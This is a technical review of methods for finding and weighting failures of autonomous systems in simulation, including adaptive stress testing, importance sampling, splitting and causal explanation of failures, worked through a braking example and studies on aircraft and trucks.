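Suppose the event reward is 0. One run misses failure by a distance of 30 and has a log-likelihood of −5, so it scores −35. Another run fails and has a log-likelihood of −40, so it scores −40. An agent that correctly maximises the reward will return the safe run. With an event reward of 10, the failing run scores −30 and the agent will return it instead.

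In general, a failure beats a safe run only if

R + d > (log-likelihood of the safe run) − (log-likelihood of the failure).

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this condition by requiring the difference between R and −d to be "sufficiently large". Narrow misses are the hard cases because d is close to zero, so R has to make up almost the whole difference in likelihood between the miss and a failure. The tester has to choose R before knowing how unlikely the failures are.

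The unit of the miss distance matters too. In the braking example, suppose d is the smallest gap in metres and the event reward R is 0. Leaving out the constant that all runs share, the run without disturbances scores −12. The most likely failure scores −2.88, and no safe run does better. If the gap is measured in tens of metres instead, the run with b = 0.3 and a = 0.8 scores best, with a log-likelihood of −0.125, a miss distance of 0.95 and a total of −1.075. The failure still scores −2.88, so the agent would return an uneventful run with a gap of 9.5 metres, and a tester might take this as evidence that the car is hard to crash. Setting R to 2 fixes this, and any value above 2.88 works here whatever the unit, since no run is more likely than the one without disturbances.

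The aircraft study probably met the condition. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision stay at least 100 feet apart, so if d is in feet, every safe run loses at least 100 points. The least likely failures that Lee and colleagues report have log-densities of about −40 to −43. A safe run would need a log-density above roughly +57 to score higher.

The 2020 derivation by Lee and colleagues makes the condition look easier to meet than it is. It starts from the sum of log-likelihoods plus the end-of-run term, and its last line replaces the sum of logs with the product of the densities but keeps the end-of-run term. The two lines can rank runs differently. In the example with R = 0, the densities are exp(−5), about 0.0067, and exp(−40), about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Under the last line, the safe run scores 0.0067 − 30, or about −29.99, and the failure scores almost exactly 0, so the failure ranks higher.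 Under the line before it, the safe run ranks higher, with −35 against −40. Lee and colleagues justify the step by the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is actually concave, but it always increases, which allows the swap when comparing two failures, since they receive the same R. It does not allow the swap when comparing a failure with a safe run. The algorithm uses the logs, so the error affects only the argument for the method.

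Two later formulations avoid choosing R. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) assigns minus infinity to every run that ends without a failure. This works in theory, but a learning agent that sometimes finds no failure would have an average reward of minus infinity, so a working program needs a finite number. The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a two-part cost function to be minimised. Safe runs keep an ordinary safety score such as robustness, which is never below the failure threshold, and failures receive −p(x). With the threshold at zero, every failure ranks ahead of every safe run without any tuning. The survey also offers a single formula, the safety score minus λ times p(x), because it may be easier to optimise. The tester then has to choose λ, which again means trading safety score against likelihood.

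Other shortcuts change which failure the agent looks for. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the Mahalanobis distance as a stand-in for likelihood. It measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the expected one, accounting for correlations. Their reward subtracts this distance at each step, whereas the normal log-density subtracts half its square. Both favor the same failure over a single step, but they can favor different ones over several. Suppose one failure needs disturbances of 2 and 2 standard deviations on two successive steps, and another needs 3.9 and 0. The summed distances are 4 and 3.9, so the reward is higher for the failure with one large disturbance. The summed half-squares are 4 and about 7.6, so the failure with two moderate disturbances has about 37 times the probability density.

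They also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every step that has passed. In a run of 50 steps, a disturbance at the last step is therefore penalized only about 61% as much as an equally unlikely one at the first. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1 so that the total reward equals the true log-likelihood.

### Tree search over random seeds

Most reinforcement learning methods require the simulator's state to choose the next disturbance. Lee and colleagues could not access the state of the collision avoidance software, so they had the agent choose random seeds instead.

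A seed is a number, or a short list of numbers, that starts a random number generator. At each step the agent passes a seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model and then advances. The simulator returns the density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which are enough to compute the reward. Because a list of seeds determines the run, the agent can use it in place of the hidden state. To return to an earlier situation, the agent restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

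The agent chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. It grows a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the list of seeds so far. One round works like this:

1. The search starts at the root and moves down the tree. At a node it has visited N times, it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c · √(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, n is how often the search has tried it, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
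2. Before picking, the search checks whether the node has fewer than k · N^α seeds. If so, it draws a new seed at random and follows that one. With the values in the aircraft study, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits, so the search has gone back to each about four times on average. Without this limit, it would draw a new seed every time and never learn which beginnings are good.
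3. On reaching a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates Q and n for each seed it chose within the tree. If the total is the highest so far, it saves the list of seeds.

At the end the search returns the saved list.

Random seeds sample disturbances from the disturbance model, so the search begins as ordinary random simulation and then spends more and more of its runs on sequences with promising beginnings. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. An agent that has found a collision with a strong gust cannot deliberately try a slightly weaker one, and has to keep drawing gusts until one happens to fit. In the braking example, it would return the colliding pair with the highest density among those it had drawn, which would be near b = 1.44 and a = 3.84 but almost never exactly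 there. The method also requires that all randomness in the simulator depend on the seed and that the simulator can output densities.

The same technique lets a tester compare two systems. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline such as its predecessor. The reward increases if the first copy fails and decreases if the second does. A last-moment swerve that no controller could survive would make both systems fail, so it is not rewarded, and the search moves towards failures that a different design would have avoided. Because the reward adds up the log-likelihoods from both copies, the failure that maximises it is not simply the most likely failure of the system under test.

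Another way to cope with a hidden state is to give the agent a memory. Koren and Kochenderfer use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. It takes its own previous disturbance and the starting conditions as input, but not the simulator's state. One trained network can search from many starting points, whereas the earlier method needed a separate search for each. In their pedestrian example, the car starts anywhere from 26.25 to 43.75 metres before the crossing. The network outputs disturbances directly rather than a list of seeds, so it can make small adjustments.

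Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a recurrent agent to test a ship's collision avoidance system. The agent steers several other vessels to cause a collision with the ship. The simulator combines models from different suppliers, whose internal workings may be hidden, and the agent observes only what the models expose. The reward guides the vessels towards chances to intercept the ship and discourages abrupt changes of course. Such terms make training practical, but unless they cancel out over a run, the run with the highest reward may not be the most likely collision.

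### Tree search against plain simulation

Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random runs from the disturbance model and keeps the best. They gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop, rather than the same number of runs, because the tree search requires extra calculations. Both methods searched for near mid-air collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters of the same kind. The tree search found more collisions as the time limit grew, while direct simulation found none at any time limit tested.

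This is good evidence that the tree search reaches rare failures sooner than random draws do. In a separate experiment with 2,000 rounds per encounter, it found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. The comparison with random simulation is weaker evidence that the method finds the most likely failure. Random simulation from a realistic model is an easy baseline to beat because it does not steer toward failures. The comparison did not include a falsification tool, which might have found collisions just as quickly. It also did not test whether the collisions were the most likely ones, which would require a problem with a known answer, such as the braking example.

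### Finding a failure that is not the likeliest

Koren and colleagues state in the 2020 formulation that the method "is susceptible to local convergence", meaning that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than all similar ones while an even more likely failure exists elsewhere. They also state that the method needs accurate models of all actors in the scenario.

Suppose the braking controller has another fault. When the sensor reads the closing speed too high by 2 metres per second or more, the controller rejects the reading as impossible and does not brake. The system then also fails at b = −2 and a = 0, only 2 standard deviations from the expected conditions. This failure has about 2.4 times the probability density of the one at b = 1.44 and a = 3.84. But if an agent has already settled on the failure at b = 1.44, every small change either makes the run safe or makes it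 less likely, so the agent has no reason to try sensor errors in the other direction. A tester who accepts its answer will miss the more likely failure.

Tree search is partly protected against this because its formula keeps returning it to branches it has explored less. The variant that Lee and colleagues use converges to the optimal solution as the number of rounds grows without limit, but this guarantee does not bound how far the search is from that solution after 2,000 rounds.

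High-fidelity simulators make the problem worse, because each run takes more computation and the tester can do fewer of them. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer therefore find failures in a fast, rough simulator and transfer them to a detailed one. Their agent starts just before the end of a known failure, with only a few disturbances left to choose, and learns to cause a failure from there. Then it starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. If it repeatedly cannot reproduce a failure, it discards that failure as a product of the rough simulator. In one of their tests, the rough simulator used time steps of 0.5 seconds and the detailed one used 0.1 seconds. Searching the detailed simulator directly took 44,800 steps to reach a failure. With a network already trained in the rough simulator, the search needed 15,230 detailed steps, after 25,600 rough ones.

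The results also show that different searches can end in failures with very different total rewards. The direct search ended with a total reward of −819.9. The search that started from the rough simulator's failure ended with −745.6, and the same method with an untrained network ended with −794.6. All three sought the most likely failure in the same scenario and the same detailed simulator, so at most one of them can have found it. If the totals are sums of log-likelihoods, as in the formula, the probability density of the best failure is about 10³² times that of the worst. The test measured how soon each search reached a failure, and longer searches might have narrowed the gap.

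A search that stops early weakens the bound on other failures. The density of the failure it finds is a lower bound on the density of the most likely failure. That density is an upper bound for all other failures only if the search found the true maximum, and the method has no way to check this.

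## The case for sampling all failures instead of one

Even a search that finds the true maximum gives the tester only one trajectory. In service, a system can encounter any trajectory that makes it fail, each as often as the environment produces it, so its safety depends on all of them. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) likewise object that falsification and adaptive stress testing tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one. They want the whole failure distribution because engineers and policymakers have to decide which failures need repair and how much risk remains.

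### Density and probability

Suppose a run depends on 101 independent normal disturbances, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The system fails if the first disturbance reaches 3, or if any of the other 100 reaches 3.5.

| Failure region | Distance of its nearest point | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First disturbance | 3 | 0.00135 |
| Each of the 100 others | 3.5 | 0.00023 |
| The 100 others together | 3.5 | 0.023 |

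The most likely failure has the first disturbance at 3 and all the others at zero. Its density is about five times that of the nearest failure in any other direction, so a perfect search returns it. But its region accounts for only 5% to 6% of the failure probability, so repairing that region alone lowers the probability from about 0.0243 to 0.0230.

The bound Koren and colleagues derive from the most likely failure applies to the probability of each path, not to the total failure probability. Here the total is 18 times the probability of the region containing the most likely failure. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) therefore counts a failure region as important if it contributes materially to the failure probability, not merely because it contains a local optimum.

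Density also depends on which variable the tester uses to describe a disturbance. Suppose another driver's reaction time is m times the usual one, and ln m is a standard normal variable. Per unit of m, the density is 0.66 at m = 0.4 and 0.33 at m = 1.2, so the quicker reaction ranks as more likely. Per unit of ln m, the densities are 0.26 and 0.39, so the slower reaction ranks as more likely. The probability that m lies between any two values is the same either way.

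### The design point

Structural engineers call the most likely failure the *design point*. It is the failure closest to the origin once every input is transformed into a standard normal variable. The first-order reliability method is built on this point, and its theory dates back to the 1980s or earlier. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), the method is still among the most important foundations of modern design codes.

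*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes the procedure. The engineer transforms the inputs into independent standard normal variables, then runs an optimiser to find the failure closest to the origin, called the design point. The design point's distance from the origin is β, and the estimated failure probability is Φ(−β), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β. The squared components of the unit vector pointing from the origin to the design point add up to 1, and each one is an importance factor that measures how much one input matters.

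In the braking example β is 2.4, so the estimated probability of collision is Φ(−2.4) = 0.0082, or about one manoeuvre in 122. This estimate is exact because the boundary between safety and collision is a straight line. The gap 12 − 3b − 2a is normal with mean 12 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so zero lies 12/5 = 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, which gives the same probability. The design point lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives importance factors of 36% for the sensor error and 64% for the lead car's braking.

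The estimate is too low if the search misses a failure region. Suppose again that the controller also ignores sensor readings that are too high by 2 metres per second or more. This fault alone has probability Φ(−2) = 0.0228, which brings the total to 0.031. An optimiser that stops at the first design point gives 0.0082, about a quarter of the true value. One that finds the nearer failure at b = −2 gives 0.0228, which still misses about a quarter. Engineers can search for several such points and combine them, as *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) suggests, but in the example with 101 regions the search would have to find 101 points.

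With many dimensions, the design point can also lose its value because almost no failures occur near it. Suppose a system has independent sensor noise at each of 100 steps, measured in standard deviations, and fails when the noise values sum to 24. The design point has noise of exactly 0.24 at every step, which puts it 2.4 standard deviations from the expected run. In actual runs, both failing and safe, the noise varies by about one standard deviation from step to step. A random run therefore lies about √100 = 10 standard deviations from the expected run, and the chance that it lies within 5 is below 10⁻¹³. The first-order estimate of the failure probability is still exact here, because the failure boundary is flat.

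A slight curve in the boundary ruins the estimate too. Suppose the system fails when

u₁ + 0.01 · (u₂² + u₃² + … + u₁₀₀²) ≥ 2.4.

The design point is u₁ = 2.4 with everything else at zero, so the first-order estimate is again 0.0082. But in a typical run the 99 squares add up to about 99, which contributes about 1 to the left side, so the system fails whenever u₁ exceeds roughly 1.4. The true failure probability is about 0.08, ten times the estimate. A tester who looks only at the design point would call the 99 small disturbances harmless, because none of them matters alone.

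*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) summarises an analysis by Katafygiotis and Zuev, who named the shell that contains nearly all the probability the "Important Ring". They showed that sampling around the design point becomes impractical for strongly nonlinear problems in many dimensions. Simulation tests of autonomous systems easily have that many dimensions, since five disturbances at each of 100 time steps make 500.

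### Scores that combine robustness and likelihood

A tester can try to get more from a single search by combining severity and likelihood into one score. The two-part cost function of Corso and colleagues assigns a failure −p(x), which may be too close to zero for a computer to represent. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, report simulated truck collisions with an average log-density of about −1,490, or a density of roughly 10⁻⁶⁴⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so all such failures would get a cost of exactly zero and the search could not rank them. The program has to rank failures by ln p(x) instead.

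The survey's other formula, c − λ · p(x), where c is the safety score, fails even with exact arithmetic. A long trajectory might have a density near 10⁻¹⁷, so unless λ is enormous, the λ · p(x) term has almost no effect and the search is just falsification, which ignores how likely a failure is. If λ is enormous, the term favors ordinary safe runs, because they have far higher densities than failures.

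The braking example shows this. With λ = 1, the most likely failure has a cost of 0 − 0.0045, while the corner that minimises robustness has a cost of about −9, so the search returns the corner. The most likely failure has a lower cost than the corner only when λ exceeds about 2,000. But once λ exceeds about 256, a nearly undisturbed run with a gap of more than 10 metres has the lowest cost, so no value of λ makes the most likely failure the minimum.

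Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, deliberately reward both severity and likelihood. They tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path, and counted a failure when two ways of computing the length of a turn disagreed by more than 10 feet. They defined a distance score d = 100 · ln(10 / disagreement), which falls below zero when the disagreement passes that limit and keeps falling as it grows. The reward is ln p − d for a safe run and 100 times that for a failure. This definition of d puts it on a similar scale to the likelihood term, ln p, which would otherwise outweigh it.

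This reward multiplies ln p − d by 100 for failures, so a failure scores worse than a comparable safe run when ln p − d is negative. If ln p is −200, a disagreement of 20 feet gives d = −69 and a reward of −13,100, and only disagreements above about 74 feet earn a positive reward. The search therefore favours severe failures more than it would with the plain sum. Moss and colleagues caution that the reward may not suit other problems.

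In 5,000 runs, the tree search found 4,394 failures and random simulation found 5. Sampling from the database of real routes, which the developers' existing tests were based on, found none. Many of the 4,394 failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only in minor details. The count therefore measures how thoroughly the search exploited a weakness, not how many different weaknesses there are or how often they would occur.

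### Estimating the total

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability is to run a Monte Carlo simulation and calculate the fraction of runs that fail. To get within about 10%, the tester needs around 100 failures, which takes about 12,000 runs for the braking example and ten million if the failure probability is 10⁻⁵.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed. The tester draws disturbances from another distribution q(x), the *proposal*, under which failures are common, and counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1 to correct for the change of distribution. In the braking example, a tester could centre the disturbance model on the most likely failure. About half the runs would then end in a collision. With 1,000 runs, the typical error of the estimate is about 5%, compared with 35% for 1,000 ordinary random runs.

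But a proposal centred on one failure can miss others. With the second fault added, the shifted proposal draws a sensor error of −2 or below about three times in 10,000. Most batches of 1,000 runs contain no such case, so the estimate comes out near 0.0082 when the true value is 0.031, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, build their proposal distribution from adaptive stress testing. Their NASA slides describe that method as finding the mode, or highest point, of the failure distribution. At each step they mix the original disturbance model with a copy shifted towards the disturbance that the trained agent would choose. They tested this on a simplified runway problem for which a formula gives the exact failure probability, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. With a training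 budget of 25,000 and ten million samples, they estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Random simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. The result shows that searching for the most likely failure can be a first stage in sampling all failures, at least where the failure regions are simple.

The best proposal distribution is the failure distribution itself, which the tester doesn't have. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) approximates it with a neural network that takes the current state and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. The method draws new trajectories from the network, accepts or rejects each according to its weight, refits the network to the trajectories it has kept, and repeats. Near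 misses count partially, so the network can learn from them before it has seen many failures.

The baselines were Monte Carlo and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method uses the same disturbance distribution in every state and repeatedly refits it to the runs closest to failure. Each trial used 50,000 simulations, and the table shows the mean absolute error over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
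|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side. The cross-entropy proposal pushed it to only one side and underestimated the failure probability by about half, as one would expect from missing one of two similar failure regions. The smallest errors in the table need some caution because the reference values are estimates from ten million random runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which gives an uncertainty of about 7%, so a measured error of 6% is within the uncertainty of the reference value.

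*Splitting* reaches rare failures without any proposal. It uses robustness as a ladder, and breaks one small probability into several larger ones. In the braking example,

P(g < 0) = P(g < 8) · P(g < 4, given g < 8) · P(g < 0, given g < 4)
= 0.212 · 0.259 · 0.150 = 0.0082.

A few hundred runs are enough to estimate each factor. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, start with 250 runs of a simulated lane change and score them with STL robustness. They discard the 25 safest and replace each with a copy of a surviving run, up to the moment its robustness first fell below the current threshold. The simulator continues each copy from there with new noise. They then lower the threshold and repeat the process until it reaches the level of a violation. The noise model imitates the errors of a real lidar detector, including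 missed vehicles.

Their table of four traffic rules gives these estimates of the failure probability, averaged over five repetitions:

| Rule | 100,000 random runs | 250 random runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 0.0000071 | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Preserve traffic flow | 0.0036 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
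| Do not outpace traffic to the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

The importance sampling column is the best evidence in this literature that a method can find many failures and still miss the likely ones. On the traffic flow rule, the number of failures rose as the proposal learned, while the estimated probability of failure fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the proposal had drifted towards a small set of unlikely failures.

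Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values on the first three rules. On the rarest rule, its average estimate was seven times too high, though the reference value is based on only about five violations. The method was also sensitive to the number of runs it discards at each stage. With a poor choice, all runs ended up with identical robustness and the process could not continue. The comparison with 250 random runs also favors splitting, which adds many partial simulations to its first 250 runs.

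When each simulation takes a lot of computation and only a few numbers describe the disturbance, a surrogate model can replace most of the simulation runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome and its own uncertainty, to the runs so far. Each round adds three new tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary of the failure region, and one inside that region, sampled in proportion to its likelihood under the disturbance model. The method then uses the finished surrogate instead of the simulator to add up the probability of failure over a fine grid.

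Moss and colleagues estimated the failure probability of a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 made the network miss the runway, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. At that rate, 999 random draws would have produced about six failures. The 999 simulations also yield a set of counterexamples and the most likely failure, so they treat estimating the probability as a task that covers the other two. Nobody knows the true probability for this network, but on three test problems with known answers, the error after 999 runs was below 1%.

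An experiment on a problem with two separate failure regions shows why all three kinds of test are necessary. With 90 runs, testing only near the boundary gave an error of 94%, while the full mixture gave 3.6%. The main limitation is that every problem tested had only one or two input dimensions, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Drawing failures in proportion

A failure probability doesn't show an engineer the failures, which they need to see to repair the system. Delecki and colleagues' 2023 method samples failures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to take long steps through a distribution. A gradient shows how the score changes when each disturbance changes slightly. Safe runs have zero density under the failure distribution, which leaves no gradient to follow, so the method replaces the sharp boundary between safe runs and failures with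 a narrow bell curve over the distance to failure. It also runs many chains from different starting points, because a single chain may never cross from one failure region to another.

For a pendulum with a neural network controller, 98% of the samples were failures, compared with 0.3% for random simulation. The samples showed that the controller resisted pushes in one direction better than in the other. In the most likely kind of failure for a lunar lander, small errors first made the ground seem slightly closer than it was, and then larger errors made it seem farther away when the lander should have increased thrust.

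It is less certain that such samples appear in their natural proportions. If each chain stays in the region where it began, the share of samples in a region depends as much on the starting points as on the region's probability. In the pendulum test, random simulation produced 30 failures, which are by definition fair draws from the failure distribution, with an average log-likelihood of −18.4. The chains averaged −24.7, so they seem to have drawn too many unlikely failures. The method also needs a differentiable simulator and controller, which rules out software that the tester receives as a closed binary.

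### A commercial trucking system

Most of these tests use simple systems. Driving tests often use the Intelligent Driver Model, a short formula for following the car ahead. Warner and colleagues ran the first comparison on commercial software, a trucking system from Torc Robotics. Torc supported the work, and three of the paper's nine authors were from the company.

In the scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At every time step, the tester adds an error to the truck's perceived position of that vehicle. The disturbance model is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. Along the road, the standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, so it is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The model represents the worst accuracy that the specification allows, not a particular sensor, and Warner and colleagues argue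 that a sensor meeting the specification should do at least as well.

They compared random simulation and AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in many image generators, to produce error trajectories. DiFS starts by simulating 500 random trajectories and keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to another vehicle. The model learns to generate similar trajectories, and the cycle repeats with the new ones it produces.

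| Method, after training | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-density of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so results on that model are weak evidence about commercial software. Both search methods found collisions that 26 hours of random simulation did not.

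DiFS found much more likely collisions than AST, even though AST was meant to find the most likely one and found far more collisions overall. Their average log-likelihoods differ by about 1,380. Both sums stop at the moment of collision, so differences in timing could explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. The AST trajectories also contain unnecessary errors. A collision requires errors that shift the other vehicle to the left, but the AST trajectories first shifted it to the right, which lowers their likelihood and serves no purpose. Warner and colleagues call this a weakness of AST and similar methods, and describe the result as mode collapse, in which all the failures follow a single pattern.

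The results also depended heavily on tuning. In trial runs with different settings, the average log-density ranged from about −1,190 to −7,510, and with the settings that gave the likeliest collisions, only 3% of runs ended in one. The search for good settings was limited, so better tuning might narrow the gap to DiFS.

DiFS found nine collisions in its 300 runs. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which it cannot do, so the study classes these as unavoidable. The other five count as failures of the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path. Another ten runs were near misses. Nine collisions are too few to show how often different failures naturally occur relative to each other, and the 3.1% describes the trained generator, not the truck. The study does not estimate the truck's failure probability. Zero collisions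 in 2,000 random runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any probability up to about 0.15%.

To diagnose failures, Warner and colleagues analyzed 300 of them from AST with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. They sorted the failures into three groups and computed a typical error trajectory for each. These trajectories reproduced collisions in every scenario they tested. The procedure would work on failures from any method, but its summary can't be more varied than the failures it is given, and these came from AST, which suffers from mode collapse.

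### What the extra information costs

The falsification competition allows at most 1,500 simulations to find a violation. The state-dependent proposals used 50,000 simulations for one estimate, which would be impractical with a simulator that takes an hour per run. The NASA example used ten million samples. The Bayesian surrogate needed fewer than 1,000, but only for two input dimensions. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), the effort often becomes large above about 20 dimensions, and finding all the significant failure regions is even harder when there are several disconnected ones.

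Sampling more failures still requires a disturbance model, and the results depend more on the model's exact values. Finding the most likely failure requires p(x) only to rank trajectories, while estimating a failure probability requires p(x) to put the right amount of probability in the tails, where data are scarcest. Moss and colleagues say that for their runway detector, both the likelihood of the most likely failure and the estimated failure probability depend largely on the choice of disturbance model.

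## What one counterexample tells an engineer

Sampling enough failures to estimate a probability can take tens of thousands of simulations. Engineers who can't run that many often work from a single failing run, and what they learn from it depends on how the search chose it. In the braking example, a search for the lowest robustness ends at the corner of the input bounds, where the sensor error b is 3 metres per second and the extra braking a is 6 metres per second squared. A search for the most likely failure ends at b = 1.44 and a = 3.84.

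| Question | Lowest robustness (b = 3, a = 6) | Most likely failure (b = 1.44, a = 3.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refute the requirement? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it show the easiest route to failure? | No | Yes, under the disturbance model |
| Does it show how bad a failure can get? | Yes, within the bounds | No |
| Does it rank repairs? | By their effect on the worst case | By their effect on one likely case |
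| Can an engineer replay it? | Yes | Yes, but a list of random seeds may not carry over to a repaired system |
| What does it mean if the search finds nothing? | The system is safe within the bounds only if the search reached the true minimum | Very little |

The gap in the corner run is −9 metres, so the car needed 9 more metres to stop. That number is useful if the bounds come from a specification that the car has to meet in full, because a little over 9 metres of extra following distance would let the car satisfy the requirement everywhere within those bounds.

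The most likely failure doesn't show how severe a collision could be. It lies on the edge of the failure region, so the gap is exactly 0 and the bumpers only just touch. An engineer who sees only this run might think that collisions will be gentle. The aircraft tests by Lee and colleagues have the same limitation, because the search gets no more reward for a collision than for two aircraft passing 90 feet apart.

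The most likely failure shows which mix of causes to expect. The sensor error takes 4.32 metres off the gap and the lead car's braking takes 7.68. In the corner run, the sensor error takes 9 metres and the braking takes 12, but those proportions come from the bounds the tester set. If the tester had allowed sensor errors of up to 5 metres per second, the sensor error would take 15 metres off the gap and look like the main problem.

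### Which parts of the run caused the failure

A failing run records everything the environment did, including things that made no difference to the failure. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, use a theory of what causes a particular event to identify the things that mattered. Their test case is a car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, they look for the smallest set of obstacles that would make the car crash in the same way without the others. The algorithm removes obstacles and reruns the simulator. Ten obstacles have 1,023 nonempty subsets, so they also offer a faster heuristic search that may miss the smallest set.

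An engineer can know what is enough to cause a crash without knowing how to prevent it. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match would start the fire, stopping one of them doesn't prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a second kind of explanation, a smallest set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. In the paper's example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 does.

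The same analysis works on the braking example if "removing" a disturbance means setting it to zero:

| Run | Gap with sensor error alone | Gap with extra braking alone | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest robustness | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| Most likely failure | 7.68 | 4.32 | 0 |

In the corner run, the lead car's braking alone is enough to cause a collision, and the sensor error only makes it worse. In the most likely failure, neither disturbance alone is enough, so an engineer could prevent that collision by eliminating either one.

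If the disturbances are independent and each one's expected value is also its most likely value, then resetting any disturbance that differs from its expected value makes a failing run more likely. If the run still fails after the reset, the original wasn't the most likely failure. So in the most likely failure, every disturbance that differs from its expected value is necessary for the failure.

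A tester can use this to check a search with little compute, by resetting the disturbances one at a time and rerunning the simulation. If any of these runs still fails, the search stopped too early. The truck collisions that AST found in Torc's software would probably not pass this check, since the early errors to the right seemed unnecessary. A failure can pass without being the most likely one. The failure at b = 1.44 passes even when the controller has the second fault, which causes a more likely failure at b = −2.

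Resetting disturbances also simplifies a counterexample from a falsification tool, but doesn't turn it into the most likely failure. Resetting the disturbances in the corner run gives b = 0 and a = 6, where the lead car's braking alone causes the collision. That failure has about a fifth of the maximum density, and it would lead an engineer to ignore the sensor.

Yaacov and colleagues say the goal of repair is to prevent a failure, and report that with their explanations they find a safe variant of a failing scene more often and faster than with earlier methods. These variants change the scene but not the controller. The explanation shows which situation the controller handles badly, but an engineer can't take obstacles off the road and still has to work out a repair.

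### Choosing between two repairs

Suppose the budget for the braking controller covers only one of two repairs. The first is a filter that limits the effect of any sensor error to that of a 2 m/s error. The second is one extra metre of following distance.

| Repair | Gap in the corner run | Gap in the most likely failure | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | 0 | 0.0082 |
| Filter | −6 | 0 | 0.0070 |
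| One extra metre | −8 | 1 | 0.0047 |

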